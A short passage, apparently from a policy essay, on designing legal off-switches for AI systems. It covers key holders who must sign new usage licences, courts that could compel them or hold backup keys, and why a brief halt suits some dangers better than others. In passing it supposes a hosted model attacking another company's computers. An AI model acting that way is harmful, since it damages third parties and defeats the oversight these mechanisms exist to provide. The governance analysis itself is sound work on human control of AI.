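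Off-switches complicate this compromise. Although companies can restart their systems when an ordinary order expires, systems whose usage licences have run out can restart only if enough key holders sign new ones. A court could order the holders to sign, but a holder in another country might refuse. Giving the court backup keys would solve that problem, but it would also let the court override any holder's veto, including a justified one.

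A short halt also suits some dangers better than others. Three days might be enough to examine a hosted model that had attacked another company's computers, but not to settle whether a planned training run was too dangerous, since experts have disagreed about such questions for years. A worried holder of the power to halt AI would want to order another halt as soon as the first ended, and could stop AI indefinitely unless the rules required new evidence each time.
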